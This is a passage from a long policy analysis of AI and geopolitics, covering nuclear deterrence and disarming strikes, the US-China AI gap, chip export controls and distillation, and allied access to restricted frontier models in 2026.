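Destroying or intercepting every warhead would be hard. Suppose a state has 60 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that none survives is p⁶⁰. If missile defences then have a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving warhead, again independently, the chance that none lands is (0.9 + 0.1p)⁶⁰.

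| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 99% | 55% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 99.4% |

An attacker able to destroy 99 percent of the launchers would still have an almost even chance of missing at least one. Missile defence lowers the chance of losing a city to 6 percent, which is still a large risk. Assuming that each launcher survives or fails independently also makes the attacker's position look better than it is, because a decoy or software fault that saves one launcher may save twenty. Submarines are an even greater problem for the attacker. If one escapes with 100 warheads and defences stop 90 of them, the other ten could kill millions of people.

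How many warheads have to survive is a political question, and experts disagree about it. Most academics think destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, since 30 warheads out of 300 would still devastate any country. American governments have long preferred damage limitation. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and believe that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. An AI might therefore increase American leverage even if it could never guarantee a perfect strike.

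### The case that deterrence will survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to make such a strike possible. They explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast about global problems.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy and getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But watching even part of the ocean would take a vast number of underwater drones, and the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

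Mobile launchers look easier to find, because the United States probably already has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could sort through these and greatly reduce the area to search. The defender could respond without advanced AI by covering roads with netting, building decoy trucks or driving the launchers faster.

The safety of the command networks is hardest to judge, because AI is improving so quickly at hacking. Winter-Levy expects an attack on them to delay retaliation at most, since nuclear states use separate systems with different software and bury some bunkers 700 metres deep. Nuclear states may be able to retaliate even without these networks. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed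 to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

Attackers have had the advantage over missile defences for decades. Interceptors have about half an hour to hit warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's ports.

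Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike either. A president relying on an AI to locate every Chinese warhead would have to risk American cities on a system that had never faced a real test. Fearon adds that thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, so no model could reliably estimate the chance of success.

AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" by producing better decoys and false signals.

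If these arguments hold, even enormous economic superiority gives a country little control over a nuclear state. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea but have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

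A nuclear state will risk much less to defend a distant island or an ally than to ensure its own survival, and better targeting could help an attacker seize such an island or an ally's territory. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. AI could therefore shift control of disputed places while leaving every nuclear power safe from conquest.

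### How a large lead could undo it

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today, but he thinks the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. The advantage shifts to the defender if AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side still pays $1 million per missile. The side leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could weaken the taboo against it.

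His argument is strongest against a rival that responds by building more missiles, because each one would cost more than the weapon that stops it. It is weaker against decoys. If a fake warhead costs $10,000 and an interceptor $100,000, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker, unless the defender's AI can tell fake warheads from real ones. The argument also holds only if the AI gap stays large for years, while satellites and interceptors go into production. Chinese public models are only months behind American ones, so China's weapons should become cheaper soon after America's do.

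Science could also move faster than navies can adapt. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that the following decade brings a century of progress. That decade would end before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and even a century of progress in sensing might not make submarines easy to find. But it shows why countermeasures may not keep up with new sensing methods as they have in the past, when states always had years to respond.

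Winter-Levy accepts this as the main exception to his argument. If AI improves very rapidly, it could create new threats faster than rivals can adapt, leaving them vulnerable for a time. He adds that the visible parts of a disarming system, such as sensors across the oceans, would give rivals warning. Better analysis of data that a state already collects would give them none, so the greatest danger is an unnoticed improvement in finding mobile launchers. An attacker would still have to find submarines at the same time.

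Fear of such a system could do harm long before the system worked. RAND researchers warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could make a rival doubt its ability to retaliate, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). That rival might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. Each of these steps makes its deterrent harder to destroy but an accidental nuclear war more likely. The rival might also consider sabotaging the leading power's AI.

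### Russia, Britain and France

Three major powers owe part of their standing to nuclear weapons and none to frontier AI. Russia is the extreme case. Its economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, and Ferguson considers it the worst placed of the major powers in AI. But it has thousands of warheads spread across silos, submarines, trucks and bombers, so it would be among the last countries an AI leader could disarm.

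Those warheads deter an invasion of Russia better than they deter smaller attacks. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed some of its strategic bombers, even though Moscow had long said that a conventional attack on its nuclear forces could provoke a nuclear response.

Britain and France have only a few hundred warheads each. Britain keeps all of its warheads on submarines, usually with one submarine on patrol, while France has both submarines and a small force of aircraft. A breakthrough in undersea sensing would therefore threaten them much more than it would threaten Russia. An attacker with an even chance of finding any given submarine would find all of a group of ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Britain and France could respond by keeping more submarines at sea, though each has only four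 that carry nuclear missiles. For now, their ally the United States is the country most likely to make the breakthrough, and Russia, which they mainly want to deter, is far behind.

Russia, Britain and France can probably count on their nuclear weapons to prevent conquest for some years, barring a very sudden advance in AI. But preventing conquest isn't enough to remain a major power. North Korea is also safe from invasion, and it isn't considered one. If AI makes the American and Chinese economies several times larger and leaves the others behind, Russia, Britain and France could lose their rank even if they keep all their warheads. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons of their own and depend on American protection even against conquest.

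## Can China match American AI?

China is the only country close enough to the American frontier to stop the United States from pulling away. If China keeps up, AI may make both countries much stronger and leave the balance between them about where it is. If it falls years behind, the premise that AI leads fade will have failed in the most important rivalry. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's compute. American companies and officials say the Chinese developers have done this partly by renting American chips abroad, smuggling chips into China and copying American models.

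### Anthropic's case for a compute lead

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper *2028* that the United States can extend its lead from a few months to between 12 and 24 months. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, and China does not match a new American model's abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the gaps stay open and Chinese models remain a few months behind, but China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

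The argument starts from China's shortage of chips. Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei's output is expected to fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, but this could happen without Huawei making less if Nvidia doubled its output.

Anthropic then argues that a lead in compute is self-reinforcing. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better training methods, and its models increasingly help to build their successors. It concludes that China can't make up for a shortage of chips by using them cleverly.

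Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because its models compete with Chinese ones and its proposals would restrict its competitors' access to chips and promote American AI abroad. That interest does not make the argument wrong. Executives at Chinese AI companies also name the chip shortage as their main constraint, although they have their own interest in saying so because they want Washington to sell them chips. The figure of 12 to 24 months is less well supported, since the paper gives no calculation for it.

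### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, who developed the diffusion theory of national power, replied within weeks in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects mainly to the timetable. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and the May paper moved the date for transformative AI to 2028. Ding also rejects the paper's claim that an army could field a new AI ability within weeks. Armed forces took decades to adopt electricity, and they benefited mostly in communications, transport and logistics.

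The timetable matters because the drawbacks of export controls take time to appear. Controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and encourage foreign suppliers to build supply chains outside US control. The United States can accept these drawbacks if AI transforms national power by 2028. But if that takes ten years or more, China may have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the United States will have used up its leverage early.

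Ding is more convincing about adoption than about the pace of AI progress. After he wrote, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes forecasts of short timelines harder to dismiss. One reader of his newsletter complained that he hardly considered the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Against that possibility, Ding cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redefine their jobs. Agents have improved since, but an army or a ministry has far more to reorganise than a team of three.

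He also objects to having only two scenarios. China could stay close to the United States in AI without its system of government spreading, just as the internet did not make China or Russia democratic.

### How much compute does a frontier model need?

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's paper comes from the company itself. In May it wrote that most gains in AI had come from using more compute. But in December Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that recent gains had come mainly from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

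A rough calculation shows how modest this is. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Assume that a large run achieves 40 percent of that:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

That is 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. A large Chinese company can probably find that many chips in one country or another.

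The disclosure is about "most" models, which may not include the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on a forum thread about the disclosure (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more computation. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He also guesses that methods discovered since then have cut the requirement to a third. If so, a follower who knew those methods could match that model with about 10²⁶ operations.

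Compute matters even when training runs are small. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, took 67 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was projected to take 7 percent by late 2026. Finding a new method takes many failed runs, though repeating it may take only one.

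By these figures, the American lead is easier to keep secret in one way but easier to copy in most others. A company can limit knowledge of a training method to a few dozen people, while nobody can hide a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city. But one engineer who changes jobs can take a whole method along, and other developers can use it at once, whereas each smuggled chip adds only a little computing power.

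The record so far suggests that Chinese developers can copy American methods. They have stayed close with very few chips, which would have been unlikely if the important methods were both secret and hard to rediscover. Compute mainly helps American companies keep developing new methods as the old ones spread. Export controls protect that advantage, but they do little to protect existing methods, which the companies must protect through their own security.

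The December disclosure is more believable because it weakens Anthropic's campaign for chip controls. But it helps the company's campaign to lower the threshold in American AI laws that apply to models above 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, a change that co-founder Sam McCandlish says could affect Anthropic more than most developers. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* also reports that he admits publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively.

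### Overseas data centres and the November rule

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips, but according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had said that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

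A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The official announcement from BIS (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one.
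- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need one, with an exception for American companies.

The rule can apply to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Malaysia would need permission to start renting its existing chips to a Chinese developer above the limit.

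The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit would prevent frontier training. It restricts smaller jobs less, because a developer could rent 700 chips in each of twenty unconnected data centres to serve customers and run experiments, freeing its chips in China for training.

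Moonshot has the most to lose because it rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access. Capacity in China could not make up for the loss, and Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

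A delay of that length would show clearly in the measured gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out in early November. If no Chinese developer released anything better before July 2027, the gap would reach ten months. That is unlikely, since Moonshot releases improved versions between flagships and has several strong domestic competitors. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, but that other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips.

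The rule is already having some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. But the rule's legal basis is in doubt. BIS had asked Congress for a law extending its authority to remote access, and WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed a bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it as of May, according to Anthropic. The government may also enforce the rule half-heartedly. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as evidence that the government disagreed over whether to issue it.

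### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Smuggling is harder to measure than renting, because most of the evidence comes from cases where people were caught. Anthropic cites American prosecutors' charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip cost $40,000 with its share of the server, the servers would hold about 60,000 chips, twice as many as the 100-day training run above requires. The charges do not show that one developer received them all. Anthropic also cites official and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

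Smuggling could therefore supply the chips for a few frontier training runs, but it is a poor way to get enough to serve hundreds of millions of users. Smugglers also have to start again with each new generation.

Chinese chipmakers are the only source of chips that Washington cannot cut off by changing its own rules. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

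These moves support Ding's warning that controls speed up self-sufficiency. Anthropic replies that China launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the controls, spent enormous sums and still cannot make enough advanced chips. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's own efforts, though the executive would benefit from imports. If the executive is right, banning imports should not speed up those efforts much.

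The two sides are partly talking about different stages of production. Export controls have given Huawei customers who adapt their software to its chips, which subsidies alone had not done, but China still lacks the chipmaking machines and memory it needs. Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to close the compute gap by 2028, though by the mid-2030s the controls may have helped create a serious competitor to Nvidia.

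### Distillation

American companies have good evidence that Chinese developers distil their models on a large scale. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. About 151 million of these belonged to an Alibaba campaign that concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Ding counters that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. That weakens Anthropic's standing to complain, but it does not show that distillation fails.

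The benefit of distillation is much harder to estimate than its volume. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that distillation gives Chinese developers about 6.5 months of progress. IFP had little evidence to draw on, and what it used included DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model.

American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 percent less data. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 percent. The Business Times' sources say better safeguards have helped delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

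The safeguards have limits. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because a customer has to see which files an agent edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can collect these actions, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train on them without seeing the reasoning. This matters for the balance of power because AI research consists largely of coding.

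Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but can hardly put it ahead, and it works only on models that outsiders can use. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch's index, while its best public model scored 179.4, so Chinese developers could not yet learn from the internal model. If American companies waited six months longer before each release, their rivals would have older models to copy, and the gap, counting unreleased models, might hardly shrink.

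### Talent and published research

Researchers who return to China take knowledge with them. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both came back from the United States. But research cited by Qian found that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and offer fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

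These numbers show that China is not draining America of talent, but methods can still leak through a few well-informed people. Chinese developers also learn from papers, blog posts and conversations, and after some months they can buy cheaper versions of the specialised training tasks that American companies paid a premium for. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying just behind another. The leading companies can publish less, but they cannot stop their employees from talking or moving to competitors.

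Ideas also flow from China to the United States. DeepSeek has published important ways to train models more efficiently, and American developers, who have many more chips, can use these methods too. Chinese efficiency gains therefore narrow the gap only while Chinese companies keep their methods secret.

### What closing the channels would do

The IFP's numbers allow a rough test of Anthropic's claim that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By its estimate, the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From the historical relation between compute and capability, it calculates that this ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and D is the number of months that Chinese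 developers gain from distillation, then

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R) − D.

With R at 16 and D at 6.5, the lead is 6.5 months, which agrees with most measurements. The table shows how the lead would change if Chinese developers had less compute, or if safeguards removed 90% of the benefit of distillation.

| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead with distillation as before | Lead with little distillation |
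|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.5 months | 12 months |
| 32 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 64 | 13 months | 19 months |

On this estimate, halving Chinese compute adds only about three months to the lead. Tom's Hardware's projection that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind is close to the second row. To reach the lower end of Anthropic's range, the United States would have to stop nearly all distillation or cut China's relative compute to about a quarter of its present level, and it would have to do more than both to reach 24 months.

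The calculation rests on uncertain assumptions. Blocking 90 percent of the data may remove much less than 90 percent of the benefit, since developers will still collect the most useful examples. According to ChinaTalk, the other forms of drafting also add to the 6.5 months. Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms makes the link between compute and capability less certain, and a single discovery in Hangzhou or San Francisco could raise capability more than doubling the number of chips. Still, the table suggests that strict enforcement could produce a lead of about a year, and that a two-year lead would require something more, such as AI research speeding up only in the United States.

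### Electricity, factories and rare earths

Qian points out that China's large electricity supply, often the first strength people mention, cannot replace missing chips, and that industry uses almost two thirds of it. The supply would matter more if Huawei could produce chips in large numbers, because China could then use more electricity to make up for their lower efficiency. China's supposed advantage in data is smaller. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and the large Chinese platforms do not share their data, so Chinese and American developers train on much the same internet.

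Manufacturing is a greater strength, though it helps China use AI rather than build it. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If AI learns to run factories and direct robots, China will have more places to use it than the United States and more companies able to build the machines. A Chinese model six months behind could then add more to national output than a better American model with fewer factories to run. The government's "AI+" programme aims at this kind of use.

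Chinese companies may not adopt AI that quickly. Ding notes that Chinese businesses overall use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud providers of its own. China has been much better at automating production than at spreading business software, so its advantage probably depends on how much of AI's value will come from physical work.

China can use rare earths to retaliate. It refines roughly 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors, drones and missiles. Refining is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of production where a few suppliers can cut others off. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production for lack of magnets.

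This leverage can make Washington hesitate to tighten chip controls, but it does not improve Chinese models. It is also likely to shrink, because other countries have deposits and can build refineries in a few years at a cost governments can easily afford. By contrast, nobody has yet reproduced the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Open-weight models abroad

Chinese developers win many foreign users by giving models away. The strategy suits companies with little compute, because customers supply their own chips. Customers can also keep their data in-house and modify the model. The American search company Perplexity offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

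Chinese developers earn little money from their popular open models. Anthropic says that businesses still adopt these models less than closed frontier models, and that investors have begun to worry about how the developers will earn revenue. Lower revenue leaves developers less to spend on chips for their next models, which may be why some now keep their best models closed.

Open weights also give Beijing less influence than a hosted service would. It cannot switch off a model that a foreign bank has downloaded, and the bank probably runs it on Nvidia chips. Chinese cloud companies would gain more leverage by hosting models in their own data centres around the world, as they do in Anthropic's second scenario. But this would use chips that China needs at home, so the compute shortage limits China's AI exports as well as its research.

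China is preparing its own export controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

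The draft suggests that Beijing believes Chinese companies have methods worth protecting. It would also give the government control over the open-weight strategy. Simple licences would let Chinese developers keep winning users abroad, but officials could refuse a licence for a future model good enough at hacking or weapons research to give China an advantage. Foreign users would then have only the last version they had downloaded.

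## Does an American lead preserve the power of Europe and other allies?

China builds its own frontier models, while America's allies mostly buy access to American ones. The fourth premise of the persistence argument is that buying access is enough to preserve the allies' power, because they share in the leader's gains. This has been true for most models so far, since American companies sell Europeans nearly everything they sell at home. But in June 2026 the US government used a single letter to bar foreigners from two models. Many allied banks and agencies also got Anthropic's best hacking model late or not at all.

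### What allies gain by buying AI

Europe could buy its AI from American companies and still keep roughly its economic rank. The EU's output now equals 71 percent of America's at market exchange rates. Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent in both economies, and European users pay part of their gain to American sellers. If the sellers take a fifth of Europe's gain, European output still grows by 8 percent, the payments add about 1.4 percent to American output, and the ratio falls to 69 percent. If they take half, the ratio falls to 66 percent, and if they take all of it, to 61 percent.

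Competition among several American companies, and from Chinese open-weight models, should keep the sellers' share low. The example also depends on European firms adopting AI as fast as American ones, which is far from certain.

Leicht and Ball warn that AI may shift revenue from wages to capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. European states depend heavily on taxes on wages, so their budgets, including those for defence, could shrink even while their economies grow.

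### How dependence becomes leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how ordinary trade can give one state power over another, and called this weaponized interdependence. Many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials searched its records for terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

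Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that frontier AI now fits this pattern, with a handful of companies and their cloud services as the hub. The panopticon effect is easy to overlook. For example, Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. An American company therefore holds the questions a foreign engine maker asks the model, and an American court could order the company to hand them over.

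Allies had some warning that Washington might use such hubs against institutions they support. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services in 2025, after American sanctions on the court, according to Bego (2026) in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to find a way around it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same reaction to AI. Copying GPS was easier in one respect, because a navigation satellite stays useful for many years. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a European alternative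 would need constant new spending.

### The order of June 2026

In early June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is especially good at hacking, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards and went to the general public. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "is-informed" letter, which lets the government impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule.

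Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Businesses that used the models through cloud providers also lost access, some in the middle of a task, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy.

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export control bureau later told Congress that other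 government departments had not reviewed the order, but that no such review was required.

The American export ban on Anthropic's most advanced models applied to allies too. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The ban also covered the security agencies of Australia, a member of Five Eyes, America's closest intelligence partnership, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

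The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, regained access to the model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards.

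The direct damage to allies was small. The models were only days old, so few companies can have depended on them, and American customers lost Fable 5 for exactly as long as European ones did. Washington also asked allies for nothing in return. The episode shows that the US government can and will cut allies off without consulting them, but it does not show that the government has used this power to extract concessions.

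American companies may also lose business in the longer term. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, which gives those customers an alternative that American export controls cannot cut off. Neither source reports how many customers have switched.

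### Late and partial access to Mythos

Access to Mythos was unequal both before and after the order. When Anthropic gave the first version to about 40 organisations in April 2026, JPMorgan was the only bank it named. Four other large American banks reportedly had the model too, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), while senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European bank that did. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, asked that all relevant institutions get access to avoid distorting competition.

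Anthropic planned to give European and British banks access to Mythos soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* reports that Japan's three largest banks gained access before them, in May. Meanwhile, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank was telling euro area banks to prepare faster for attacks that used Mythos. They had to prepare without access to the model, which their American competitors were using to find flaws in their own systems.

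Britain started with an advantage among governments because its AI Security Institute was the only foreign partner on the first list, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the offer fell through days later because of the export order. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British institute received, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

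Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had reviewed them. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The American government thus changed Britain's access twice in about three weeks.

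Washington caused only some of these delays. Anthropic itself chose the American banks first, and the EU spent months negotiating over the type and scope of ENISA's access. One open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. A promise from the US government would not have prevented either delay.

ENISA got a Mythos model five months after the first one appeared in April. Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by six to seven months, so alliance with the United States put the agency only a month or two ahead of a country that waited to download a Chinese model. The advantage was somewhat larger than that because ENISA got Mythos 5, which is newer than the April version, but it was still small for a group of America's closest partners.

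A declaration signed in San Francisco in November on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI was a step towards a more orderly system. The UAE, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and several other governments attended the signing, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), which names no EU member among those present. The commitments it describes concern theft and illicit transfers. They make allies look like safer customers to America but do not guarantee them access to any model.

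### Forecasts for the middle powers

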